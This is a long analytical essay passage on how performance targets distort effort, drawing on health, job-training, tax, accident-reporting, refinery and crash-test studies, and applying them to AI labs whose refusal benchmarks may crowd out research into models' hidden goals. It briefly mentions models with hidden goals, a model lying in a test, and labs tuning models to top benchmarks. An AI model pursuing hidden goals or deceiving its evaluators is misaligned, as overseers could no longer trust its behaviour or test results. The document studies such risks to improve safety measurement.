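Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can you get what you pay for?*, had a comparison group from the start. In 2002 the insurer PacifiCare announced bonuses for Californian medical groups (organisations of doctors) that met targets on five measures of care. It paid no such bonuses to the medical groups it worked with in Oregon and Washington. PacifiCare had published quality ratings in both regions since 1998, so Mullen and colleagues could separate the effect of money from the effect of publicity.

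PacifiCare accounted for only about 15% of the groups' revenue from fixed payments per patient, and an average group could earn at most about $30,000 a year in bonuses. In 2003 PacifiCare joined a larger scheme with five other insurers. Together the six accounted for 60% of that revenue, and potential bonuses rose roughly tenfold. The table shows changes in California relative to the Northwest, in percentage points.

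| Measure | Rewarded? | Small bonuses, 2002 | Large bonuses, 2003 | Large bonuses, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer screening | Yes | 0.0 | +3.5 | +6.0 |
| Breast cancer screening | Yes | −1.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Chlamydia screening | Only in 2004 | −2.5 | −5.3 | −1.6 |
| Appropriate use of antibiotics | No | −0.6 | −2.1 | −4.0 |
| Management of cholesterol-lowering drugs | No | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

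Cervical cancer screening improved once the bonuses became large, but breast cancer screening showed no statistically significant change. Mullen and colleagues expected chlamydia screening to benefit, because a computer system that reminds women to book one test can remind them to book another. Chlamydia screening fell instead, and the decline shrank when groups began to earn a bonus for it. They suggest that adding a test to a reminder system still takes resources, which a group has little reason to spend without a reward.

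This suggests caution about the example of the invented lab, where shared testing software let a reward for refusals increase work on hidden goals too. The Californian groups may also have had tools that could serve both purposes, but nobody paid them to use those tools for the second one. Similarly, a lab might not adapt its testing software to hidden goals unless someone has time to do it.

A small reward may not protect a task either. PacifiCare paid a bonus for prescribing preferred antibiotics, but the larger scheme didn't reward this. Performance fell by 2.8 points relative to the Northwest in 2003 and by 3.4 in 2004. In Mullen and colleagues' model, effort on a task depends on how much it pays compared with the alternatives. If they are right, a lab could still do less work on hidden goals when customers rewarded that work slightly and refusals much more.

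Still, Mullen and colleagues concluded that the schemes caused neither a major improvement nor a notable disruption in care, which is fair given the uneven results. The fall in appropriate antibiotic use, for example, is only weakly significant and is based on five observations from the Northwest. The researchers tested many measures, so a few would probably have changed by chance. They also had no data on the parts of care that PacifiCare didn't track, such as how long doctors spent listening to patients.

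PacifiCare's first target for childhood immunisation had no effect because it was out of reach, which made the size of the bonus irrelevant. The threshold was 45%, when the best rate any group had recorded in 2000 was 15.38%.

### Report cards for nursing homes

In April 2002 the agency that runs Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, introduced report cards for nursing homes in six pilot states. It then extended them to the whole country. The cards compared homes on measures of residents' health, such as the percentage who needed help with daily activities.

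Families could already find out a good deal about a nursing home. Inspectors visited about once a year, checked roughly 190 aspects of quality and issued a public citation for each one that fell below the minimum standard. The citations were hard to compare, so the agency turned some aspects of quality into simple figures. The main change was that families could compare those aspects more easily. AI labs publish long documents about their models' safety, and a leaderboard similarly makes a small part of that information easy to compare.

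Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes improved on the reported dimensions of quality and got worse on the unreported ones. Demand began to respond to the published measures, which gave homes a commercial reason to improve them. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality, which suggests they were dividing those resources differently. Their situation is similar to that of the invented lab with a fixed safety budget.

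Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, explains how the staggered launch helps to isolate the effect of the report cards. For a few months, only homes in the pilot states had them. If, for example, average citations for care the cards didn't cover rose from 4.0 to 5.0 in the pilot states and from 4.0 to 4.2 elsewhere, 0.2 of the pilot states' increase would reflect national trends and the remaining 0.8 would be the estimated effect of the cards. Inspectors issue the citations, so a home couldn't produce this pattern just by reporting more flattering figures about itself.

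The companion paper covers 5,434 homes inspected between January and September 2002, of which 1,035 were nonprofit. The nonprofit homes had fewer citations than the for-profit ones. But they responded to the report cards just as strongly, improving reported care and letting unreported care get worse, even though one might expect a charity to protect care that families can't easily see. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on unreported care.

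The multitask model can explain why a better starting point gave no protection. Suppose the invented lab valued hidden-goals work at 1.5 per unit instead of 1. With *g* = 0.5 and no reward for refusals, it would do 1.33 units of that work instead of 0.67. But a reward of 0.5 for refusals would still reduce that work by a third of a unit, the same as before. A lab that cares more about the unmeasured task starts with more of that work, but it loses less only if its leaders grow more alarmed as the work declines. A lab's sincere commitment to safety may therefore be weaker evidence against premise 4, the claim that nothing protects unmeasured work, than it first appears.

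Lu warns against concluding that overall quality fell. If the reported measures were the ones that mattered most to residents' health, the shift could have been a good use of limited resources. Citations can also miss a decline in quality, because an inspector issues one only when care falls below the minimum. A home could go from excellent to adequate without receiving any. The inspections may also have limited the damage, because a home that neglected unreported care too badly would be cited, but a lab that neglects its hidden-goals team faces no comparable inspection.

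### Waiting-time targets and deaths

In the early 2000s the English government set strict waiting-time targets for hospitals and ambulance services, and published star ratings based partly on them. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how managers responded. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In some areas, the recorded times clustered suspiciously just under eight minutes, with very few just over, because staff had "corrected" them. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department, because the four-hour limit on waits in the department began only when patients came in.

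These tricks made the figures less accurate, but another of Bevan and Hood's cases is much closer to effort substitution. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost some of their vision as a result. New and returning patients needed the same specialists, so the two kinds of appointment competed for those specialists' time. The harm came to light because a doctor could examine the returning patients and trace the damage to a cancelled or delayed appointment.

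A target that people game can still do a lot of good. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied the four-hour target for emergency departments. An unusually large number of patients left or moved to a ward just before the limit. Gruber and colleagues estimated the distribution of waiting times without the target, and used the difference to identify the patients it affected. These patients waited about 19 minutes less. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital, sometimes apparently just to meet the target. Deaths among affected patients nevertheless fell by about 14%, which Gruber and colleagues attribute mainly to the shorter waits.

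Deaths are a useful check because the target didn't reward hospitals for preventing them, and because they are much harder to misreport than waiting times. If doctors had rushed emergency patients so much that careless treatment did more harm than faster treatment did good, the death rate should have risen. Harm elsewhere in the hospital is harder to rule out, because if a hospital moved nurses from its wards to meet the target, the patients who suffered might never have visited the emergency department.

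Researchers disagree more about an American penalty for hospital readmissions. Since 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals with unusually high rates of readmission within 30 days for conditions including heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. A hospital can lower its rate by keeping patients well after they leave, but also by turning away patients who need to be readmitted.

Hospitals facing a penalty for readmissions seem to have both improved care and become more selective about which returning patients they admitted. *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) compared hospitals by how much they stood to lose and found that the penalty explained about two thirds of the fall in readmissions over the period. Roughly half of the hospitals' response came from better care and the rest from selective admission. Deaths from heart attacks also fell.

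Rishi Wadhera and colleagues had reported in 2018 that deaths soon after leaving hospital rose among patients with heart failure and pneumonia after the programme began, mostly among those who hadn't been readmitted. They found no such rise for heart attacks, so their results and Gupta's could both be right. Also in 2018, Rohan Khera and colleagues found that deaths after discharge for heart failure were already rising before the programme, and that the programme didn't speed up the rise.

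The dispute is partly about method. Wadhera and Khera each looked for changes in national trends, which other events could have caused. Gupta avoids that problem by comparing hospitals but, like the study of Texas schools, can't detect an effect common to all the hospitals. All three examined deaths among patients with the conditions the programme targeted, so their results can't show whether hospitals took time and staff away from other patients.

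## Public agencies and hazardous industries judged by targets

Studies of American job-training centres came closer than the hospital studies to showing how staff spent their time. Researchers could also compare the centres' scores with the training's actual effect on trainees' earnings, which a large experiment had measured.

### Job-training centres that chose when to count

Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 600 local centres trained disadvantaged Americans for work. Centres that met their performance standards typically received extra funding. In the early years, the most important measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day they formally left the programme.

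The centres had some choice over that day because they had up to 90 days after a trainee's course ended to report whether the trainee was employed. A centre could report trainees with jobs at once and delay reporting the rest until they found work or the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke studied this behaviour in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004). Their later survey, *Measuring Government Performance* (2011), reports that the choice of date alone raised the employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

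At the end of each year, centres could also choose when to report people who had finished their courses. Suppose the standard is 60% and a centre has reported 100 people so far. It can report another 20, all unemployed, now or next year.

- If 75 of the 100 had jobs, the centre can report all 20 and still pass, with 75 out of 120, or 62.5%.
- If 63 had jobs, it can report only five of the 20, which brings it to exactly 60%. It holds the other 15 back.
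- If 55 had jobs, it has already failed, so it reports all 20 now to improve its chances next year.

Real centres behaved much like this. At the end of the year, centres that were doing very well or very badly against the standard reported unemployed trainees sooner.

Courty and Marschke found evidence that manipulating dates made training less effective. Training raised people's earnings by less at the centres that manipulated dates more. Centres were also more likely to cut courses short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who were in training that month gained less from it. Courty and Marschke think staff were spending time on the year-end figures instead of on training. The comparison between centres is weak evidence for this, because a badly run centre might both manipulate its dates and train people poorly. Bad management is a harder way to explain the June results,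 since it should affect training all year.

A Chicago teacher who altered answer sheets lost little teaching time. At the job-training centres, however, gaming the scores seems to have taken up hours that trainees needed. A lab could lose useful work in a similar way if its researchers spent weeks testing many versions of a model to find the one that scored best on a benchmark.

### A score that said little about the training

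Even if centres had recorded dates honestly, the employment rate and the wage measures would have been poor measures of their work. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) explain in *Performance Standards and the Potential to Improve Government Performance* that most standards measured how well trainees were doing afterwards rather than how much the programme had helped them. Suppose one trainee would have earned $15,000 a year without a course and earns $15,500 after it, while another goes from $4,000 to $7,000. The first trainee raises the centre's score more, although the second gained six times as much.

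Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, tested how much this mattered. An experiment at 16 centres had randomly determined which accepted applicants could start training and which had to wait 18 months. Heckman and colleagues used the difference between the two sets of applicants to estimate the gains from training for 43 overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age, education and time since their last job. They then compared each group's gains with its results on the performance measures.

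Scores were only weakly related to gains, and higher scores often went with smaller gains. Among women, each extra dollar in a group's average hourly wage on leaving the programme went with a gain about $578 smaller over 18 months. No measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in gains. Measures based on employment did somewhat better for men. Many of the group estimates are imprecise, which would weaken any correlation, so these results are better evidence that the scores were uninformative than that they were misleading.

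Critics had expected the centres to practise "cream skimming", choosing the applicants who would do well anyway. In *Program Participation Data and Cream Skimming*, Heckman and Smith found only modest evidence of it at the stages that staff controlled. In Corpus Christi, Texas, the only site in the experiment with good data on applicants, caseworkers preferred people with relatively poor prospects, even though accepting them was likely to lower the centre's score. Premise 4 of the crowding-out argument, that nothing else protects unrewarded work, seems to have been false there. The rewards were fairly weak and went to the centre's budget, so caseworkers could follow their own sense of who needed help. But Carolyn Heinrich found that staff at a centre in Illinois did select people with the performance standards in mind.

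In the early 1990s the Department of Labor tried to improve its measures because officials believed that centres were favouring quick job placements over serious training. It began checking on trainees three months after they left, and dropped a measure that rewarded centres for keeping costs down. Gerald Marschke found in a 2002 study that the two changes worked against each other. The later check seemed to encourage intensive training of the kind that raises long-term earnings. But without the cost measure, centres offered more classroom vocational courses, which were the longest and most expensive kind of training and raised earnings least. The cost measure, which officials had thought was a distortion, had discouraged centres from offering their least useful courses. As with the AI safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested, plausible arguments were a poor guide to which measure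 was distorted.

In a 2008 paper, Courty and Marschke used the new follow-up measures to test Goodhart's law. They found some evidence that the measures became less closely correlated with the true benefits of training once centres were judged by them. Some centres may have learned to offer short-term help, such as transport allowances, that kept people in work until the follow-up date.

Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, reviewed the evidence on such systems. Most of it showed that the systems had not increased the average benefit of training but had led to cream skimming and other strategic behaviour. Heckman and colleagues point out, however, that their data can't show whether the standards made staff work harder. If staff did work harder, every group of trainees might have benefited, and a comparison between groups wouldn't reveal it.

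### Tax collectors who raised revenue and bribes

Rewards can also cause harm unrelated to neglected tasks. For *Tax Farming Redux* (2016), Khan, Khwaja and Olken worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, to test bonuses for property tax collectors. They randomly assigned the province's 482 tax areas, each with a team of three officials, to one of three bonus schemes or a comparison group. For two years, teams with bonuses shared an average of 30% of what they collected above a benchmark based on past revenue, and many officials at least doubled their pay.

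One scheme rewarded only revenue. Another adjusted the bonus according to taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of tax assessments, which independent surveyors measured. The third used wider criteria and let the tax department use its judgement. The table compares areas under each scheme with areas that had no bonuses. Satisfaction is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis of the bonus | Current-year revenue in the second year | Taxpayers' satisfaction |
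|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | +16% | −0.01 |
| Revenue, satisfaction and accuracy | +8% | +0.03 |
| Wider criteria and judgement | +4% | −0.05 |

The 4% increase is statistically indistinguishable from zero, as are the first two differences in satisfaction. Overall, the bonuses raised total revenue by about 10% and did not change the accuracy of assessments. Anyone who looked only at revenue, satisfaction and accuracy would have concluded that the revenue-only scheme worked well without serious side effects.

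But the going rate for a bribe rose by 594 rupees, or about 32%, and taxpayers said people paid bribes more often. Suppose an owner owes 10,000 rupees in tax, and the collector records only 4,000 in return for a bribe of 2,000. With a 30% bonus, recording the missing 6,000 would earn the team 1,800, so the collector now wants a bribe of 3,800 to leave it unrecorded. The owner still saves 2,200 by paying the bribe. An owner who is more afraid of getting caught may refuse and pay the full tax.

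Khan and colleagues found signs of both responses. Most owners paid no more tax but reported higher bribes. A small number of properties, often valuable commercial ones, moved to an accurate assessment, and these accounted for essentially all the extra revenue. Over half the properties that collectors listed as new dated from before 2011, so the collectors had probably known about them for some time. Inspectors didn't report working longer hours, but they seemed to spend more time in the office and less in the field.

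The evidence on bribes is weaker than the evidence on revenue. Few people would say whether they had paid a bribe, so the surveyors asked what the owner of a similar property would pay, and the estimated increase is only weakly significant. If bribes did rise, this harm differs from effort substitution, because the bonus strengthened collectors' bargaining position at the expense of taxpayers who had no part in the arrangement. AI safety scores could create a comparable problem if a lab and its evaluator both stood to gain from a flattering result.

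### China's ceilings on accidental deaths

Tax revenue and employment rates measure only part of what a government wants from its agencies. A count of accidental deaths is much closer to the goal of a safety policy, so rewarding officials for a lower count should leave less room for distortion. From 2004, China's central government gave each province annual ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings.

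If a province's ceiling is 1,000 deaths, officials can't control the total to within a few deaths, even with good safety work, because chance alone will typically move a number of that size by about 30. Totals from 991 to 1,000 should therefore be roughly as common as totals from 1,001 to 1,010. Fisman and Wang found a sharp break in every category of accident, with many reports at or just under the ceiling and far fewer just above it. Officials could produce such a break by leaving out a few deaths or recording them somewhere else, whereas safer roads and mines would lower totals generally without creating a break at exactly the number that mattered for promotion. The English ambulance times that clustered just under eight minutes were suspicious for the same reason.

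This method detects manipulation only near the ceiling. It would miss a province that hid 300 deaths every year and always finished far below its ceiling. The break also does not prove that the ceilings failed to save lives. Provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives reported larger falls in accidental deaths, and Fisman and Wang suggest that incentives at the two levels of government reinforced each other. The falls may be real, although the added incentives also gave city officials more reason to hide deaths.

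Fisman and Wang also checked whether officials comfortably under the limit had inflated their death totals to get an easier target the next year, since a province's ceiling depended partly on its deaths in the previous year. They found no evidence of this.

The main weakness of the Chinese scheme was that the people it judged could influence the count. A safety score for AI labs based on real incidents would be less distorted than a refusal benchmark, but it would have the same weakness if the labs decided what to report.

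### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A gauge showed the level falling when it was rising, and a high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid burst out of a vent stack near trailers where contractors were working, and the vapour caught fire.

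The refinery had been getting safer by the measure BP relied on most. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the explosion, found that the site's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history. This rate is the number of work injuries needing more than first aid for every 200,000 hours worked. A death raises the rate no more than a broken finger does, so it could reach a record low in a year when accidents at the refinery killed three workers.

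Engineers distinguish personal safety, which means preventing injuries such as falls and cuts, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. Handrails and gloves improve personal safety, while process safety depends on things like working gauges and sound pipes. After the explosion, BP appointed an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker to examine its five American refineries. The Baker Panel (2007) concluded that BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. It added that other companies had done the same.

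The mistake is understandable, because injuries happen often enough for a company to compare sites and years, while disasters are too rare for that. Suppose a refinery has 20 injuries a year and a 1% annual chance of an explosion that would do as much harm as 10,000 injuries. The expected harm from an explosion is then equivalent to 100 injuries a year. If the manager halves the number of injuries but lets maintenance slip so that the chance of an explosion rises to 1.2%, the refinery becomes more dangerous overall, because it avoids 10 injuries a year but adds expected harm equivalent to 20. Yet the chance of getting through ten years without an explosion falls only from about 90% to about 89%, so the manager's record will very likely look like a success.

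Texas City is good evidence for premise 2, that scores can miss properties that matter for safety. It is less clear evidence for premise 1, which requires that work on injuries took resources away from process safety. The Chemical Safety Board put much of the blame on cost-cutting and pressure to keep production going. Those pressures could have led BP to neglect the equipment even if nobody had counted injuries.

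The injury rate may have done its damage by reassuring BP's executives. Alarmed leaders can protect unmeasured work, but a record low injury rate gave these executives less reason to worry or to resist the next budget cut. A lab's refusal score could have the same effect if its leaders took it as evidence about the safety of the model as a whole. The hidden-goals team could then lose funding to a different part of the company, even if no researchers moved to refusals.

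### Crash tests on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers, rates cars using crash tests. In 2012 it introduced a test in which a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front end. The test is severe because the impact misses most of the structures that absorb energy in a frontal crash. The institute tested only the driver's side. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and about three quarters of the redesigned vehicles had earned the top rating of "good".

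The institute then ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all of which had a good rating on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on both. Three of the others would have been "acceptable", two "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor". The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's passenger side than into its driver's side. Some manufacturers had visibly reinforced only one side, but other cars performed differently on each side even though the structures looked the same.

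In 2017 the institute began publishing passenger-side ratings. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars it rated earned a good score. The institute also required a good or acceptable passenger-side rating for its highest award for 2018 models. Manufacturers were evidently able to protect passengers when they had a reason to.

The SUV results clearly show that manufacturers responded to the part of the car that earned a rating, but they don't establish that this crowded out passenger protection, because the institute hadn't measured that protection before it began rating the driver's side. Passengers in the older designs may have been no better protected, in which case the test improved one side and left the other alone. Reinforcing the driver's side may even have helped passengers a little in some models.

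The institute had also expected some of this. It said it had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. This order was sensible because every car on the road has a driver and many have no front passenger. Narrow scores do less harm when the people who set them start with the most valuable part and intend to measure the rest.

### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

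A refusal benchmark resembles an injury rate. Harmful requests are frequent, each one has a fairly clear outcome, and a lab can see within weeks whether its model is improving. A hidden goal that led to a catastrophe would be more like the explosion, and a lab could learn little about the risk from years without a catastrophe. If most harm from AI instead comes from frequent, moderate failures, car safety is the better comparison, because crashes happen often enough for researchers to check whether highly rated cars protect people in real accidents.

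Refineries also have warning signs that AI labs may lack. In the years before the explosion, the same unit at Texas City had eight serious releases of flammable material from its vent stack, and the tower overfilled during most startups. BP could have counted these events, and process engineers could have explained how they might lead to a disaster. Alignment researchers agree less about which small failures precede large ones. A model that lies in a test might be showing an early form of a dangerous goal, or it might just be clumsily trying to finish its task. The failures that are easy to provoke in current models may also differ from those of more capable ones, as Ryan Greenblatt argued about planted flaws.

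The effects of a target are also harder to detect when there are few producers. Khan and colleagues could detect a rise of about 10% in revenue because they had 482 tax areas and could choose at random which ones got bonuses. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and they all face much the same customers and raters. If three of them cut their work on hidden goals after a leaderboard appeared, nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether the leaderboard was the cause. Looking for clusters just below a limit, as Fisman and Wang did, also requires many reports. But investigators can examine a few companies closely. The Baker Panel and the Chemical Safety Board learned what had gone wrong at BP by reading internal documents and interviewing staff, though this was after people had died, when BP could hardly refuse.

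The largest difference is that researchers in these cases eventually found a way to measure what the earlier scores had missed. The job-training experiment measured gains in earnings, Khan and colleagues asked about bribes, and the crash-test engineers moved the barrier to the other side. No equally simple step would reveal whether a commercial model has a hidden goal. The quick improvement in passenger protection is therefore a poor guide to how labs would respond to criticism of a narrow safety score, because they might want to fix the missing property but not know how to test for it.

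The cases that researchers can study are a biased sample, because a distorted score becomes a published example only if someone later measures what the score left out or a disaster exposes the distortion. Otherwise, a badly distorted safety score looks the same as a good one.

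## How rewards change the motives of people who already care

Caseworkers in Corpus Christi accepted applicants with poor prospects even though this was likely to lower their training centre's score. Researchers who study hidden goals may resist incentives in the same way. Many of them presumably chose alignment work because AI worries them, and if they keep doing it regardless of what customers reward, premise 4 of the crowding-out argument is false. But their concern can protect unmeasured work only if it persists after rewards are introduced.

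Motivation crowding-out would make people care less, whereas effort substitution only changes how they spend their time. In the earlier examples, the invented lab valued each unit of refusals work and hidden-goals work at 1 for its own reasons, and customers' rewards never changed that value. Suppose instead that a reward of 0.5 for refusals makes the staff care less, so that this value falls to 0.5. The table shows the results when the tasks compete as before (*g* = 0.5).

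| Situation | Refusals work | Hidden-goals work |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reward, motives unchanged | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Reward, staff care less about refusals only | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reward, staff care less about both tasks | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reward later removed, staff still care less about both | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The effect on hidden-goals work depends on how widely staff lose interest. If they lose interest only in refusals, the loss cancels out the reward and hidden-goals work doesn't suffer. If they lose interest in safety work generally, hidden-goals work stops, and removing the reward brings back only half of it. *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) points out that most psychologists had assumed, without checking, that people lose interest only in the rewarded task.

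### When a small payment is worse than none

In a 1971 experiment, the psychologist Edward Deci paid some students to solve puzzles. When they were later free to do as they liked, they spent less time on the puzzles than students he had never paid. Gneezy and Rustichini wanted to know whether a reward could also make people perform worse while it was still on offer.

In one experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa took a test of 50 questions, chosen so that the results would depend mostly on effort. Everyone received 60 shekels for attending. One group of 40 got nothing more, and the others earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. In a second experiment, pairs of teenagers went door to door collecting for charity. Some pairs were volunteers, and others received an amount equal to 1% or 10% of what they raised.

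| Payment | Average result |
|---|---|
| Test: nothing per answer | 28.4 correct answers |
| Test: 0.1 shekels | 23.1 |
| Test: 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| Test: 3 shekels | 34.1 |
| Collection: nothing | 239 shekels raised |
| Collection: 1% | 154 |
| Collection: 10% | 219 |

In both experiments, a small payment produced the worst results. The published version, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), concludes that larger payments improved performance among people who were offered money, but that offering money could be worse than offering none.

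The harm from small payments is less certain than the averages suggest. In both experiments, the difference between a small payment and none is only weakly significant. Much of that difference came from people who hardly tried. Eleven students with the smallest payment got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six unpaid students, and the gap between the two groups is no longer significant when these low scorers are excluded. Among the ten best pairs of collectors, however, those paid 1% still raised clearly less than the volunteers.

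Gneezy and Rustichini also asked other students to act as employers, who would earn money from someone else's correct answers. Of these students, 87% chose to pay that person 0.1 shekels an answer from their own earnings, the payment that had produced the worst results. People who design rewards for labs may be no better at predicting when a small reward will backfire.

Gneezy and Rustichini's best-known study, *A Fine is a Price* (2000), tested a penalty at ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels for a delay of more than ten minutes. Late pickups at those centres rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16. When the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, the average didn't fall back, and was about 19 over the last four weeks of the study. There was no similar rise at the four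 centres that never had a fine.

Parents may have stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for the extra time, but Gneezy and Rustichini prefer the explanation that the fine gave them new information. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. A published pass mark for AI safety could similarly reassure a lab's managers if they had feared that customers or officials would ask for much more.

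### What a reward tells people

A reward can also reveal what the person offering it thinks of the work. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) models an employer who knows more than the worker about how unpleasant a task is. Suppose a junior researcher values a project at 10 and rates its unpleasantness at 8 on the same scale, so they would do it without a bonus. Their manager then offers a bonus worth 3. The researcher takes this as a sign that the project is more unpleasant than they thought, and raises their rating to 12. With the bonus the project is worth 13, so they still do it. When a similar project comes up without a bonus, they turn it down.

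In this model, the bonus increases effort while it is paid but reduces it afterwards. Similarly, British family doctors' recorded care often fell further when payments ended than it had risen when they began. Effort substitution can explain some experiments with rewards, since people paid per puzzle tend to choose easy ones and learn less. But as Bénabou and Tirole note, it can't explain why people who have been paid say they find the activity less interesting.

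Their explanation applies only if the employer knows something the worker doesn't and is more willing to offer a reward when the task is unattractive or the worker is less able. Customers know less about models' hidden goals than the researchers who look for them, so a leaderboard is unlikely to persuade an experienced researcher that the work is dull. The explanation fits better when a manager offers bonuses to new staff.

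The model also shows how an observer could wrongly blame rewards for low effort. If managers offer the largest bonuses for the jobs that people least want to do, large bonuses and low effort will often occur together, even when every bonus increases effort. A survey that found demoralised staff at the labs with the biggest safety bonuses would therefore be weak evidence that the bonuses had demoralised them.

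Volunteers and blood donors usually know what they are being asked to do. For them, Bénabou and Tirole propose a different explanation in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, which is that a reward makes it harder to tell whether someone acts from conviction. For example, 20 people at a lab might work on refusals for no extra pay because they think it matters, and their colleagues can see this and admire them for it. If the lab then introduces a bonus and 20 more people join for the money, nobody can tell the two groups apart. The original 20 get less admiration, and any who were there partly for that reason may leave. A bonus can also make people less sure of their own motives, which can have the same effect.

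In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier found experimental evidence that money made the desire to be well regarded a weaker motive for doing good, so paying people was more likely to backfire when others could see the good deed.

Under this explanation, a bonus could move some researchers towards unmeasured work instead of away from it. A bonus for work on refusals makes that work a less convincing sign of commitment. Work on hidden goals still earns nothing extra, so it remains a good sign, and researchers who want to show that they care might switch to it. Nobody has tested this at a lab, and the effect would be small if colleagues mostly admired whoever raised the score.

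### Hiring people who share the mission

An organisation can sometimes avoid strong rewards by hiring people who share its goals. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, study organisations with a mission, such as schools, charities and some companies, whose workers value a project's success for its own sake. In their model, a worker's effort is the project's chance of succeeding, and it equals the bonus for success plus the value the worker places on success. If the worker has no attractive offers elsewhere, the best bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the organisation and to the worker, or zero if the worker values it more.

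Suppose success is worth 0.4 to the organisation.

| Worth of success to the worker | Best bonus | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 40% |

The organisation that pays no bonus does best because of the people it has hired. A larger bonus would still make any one of these workers work harder, since Besley and Ghatak assume that money leaves a worker's own motives intact. Their case for weak rewards therefore doesn't depend on motivation crowding-out.

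Workers in this model care about a particular mission, so hiring people who care about safety in general may not be enough. Someone who joined a lab to stop its models from helping terrorists might be glad to move from research on hidden goals to work on refusals. An organisation must also pay larger bonuses when its workers have good offers elsewhere, even if they share its aims. And workers lose motivation if the organisation drifts from the mission they signed up for. Besley and Ghatak give the example of a donor who makes a gift conditional on a change of mission. Customers who pay only for refusals could similarly reduce the motivation of researchers who joined to work on hidden goals.

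The model gives each worker only one task, so it can't be used to tell whether committed staff would protect an unmeasured task. Lu's nursing home study is more direct evidence, and it is discouraging, because unreported care slipped as much in nonprofit homes as in for-profit ones. Staff may also have little say over what they work on. In the ten-person safety team, the head of safety moved two researchers to refusals, and their concern about hidden goals made no difference. Their concern would have mattered if they had persuaded the head of safety not to move them, or if the lab had expected them to resign. Even if they resigned, they might only move the work to an organisation that shares their priorities, which would preserve some research on hidden goals but leave the lab with less of it.

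### Hairdressers who sold condoms for stars

Rewards don't always weaken the motives of people who care. In *No margin, no mission?* (2014), Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack worked with a public health organisation in Lusaka, Zambia, that trained hairdressers and barbers to promote HIV prevention and sell female condoms. They randomly assigned all the participating salons in each neighbourhood to one of four schemes. One group of sellers volunteered, a second kept 10% of the price of each pack, a third kept 90%, and a fourth earned no money but got a star for each pack, stamped on a thermometer poster that showed their contribution to the community's health.

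Over a year, the volunteers bought an average of 7 packs to sell, beyond the 12 that everyone had to buy at the start. Sellers who earned stars bought 7.7 more than the volunteers. Neither cash scheme made a detectable difference. Ashraf and colleagues could rule out a fall of more than 0.12 standard deviations under the 10% scheme, which is evidence against a harmful effect of small payments. The equivalent figure in Gneezy and Rustichini's work was 0.54.

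To measure commitment, the researchers gave each seller some money during training and invited them to donate part of it to a charity for people with HIV. Sellers who gave more than the median later sold more condoms. They also responded more strongly to both stars and money, which is the opposite of what we would expect if rewards crowded out motivation.

Ashraf and colleagues gave some of the other salons a poster that looked the same but showed average sales in the area. It had no effect, so the stars didn't work simply as advertising. Stars were more effective where more neighbouring salons could also earn them, which suggests that sellers cared how they compared with their peers.

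This was a weak test of cash rewards because few customers wanted the product, so even the top fifth of sellers in the 90% scheme made only 3.5% of their annual earnings from it. Cash did raise sales among the poorest sellers, to whom it mattered more.

The result suggests a risk for AI labs. The sellers most committed to the cause were also the most attracted by a visible score that stood for it. A public safety ranking is a similar score, so the researchers who care most about safety might be especially keen to raise it. They could leave the hidden-goals project to do so, even though they cared about safety as much as ever. Ashraf and colleagues recorded only condom sales and related effort, so their results don't show whether the hairdressers neglected other work.

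### Research that fails before it succeeds

People know how to sell condoms and collect for charity, but much alignment work is exploratory, because nobody yet knows which methods will find a hidden goal in a capable model. Rewards can discourage exploratory work even when the researchers' motives are intact and the score is accurate.

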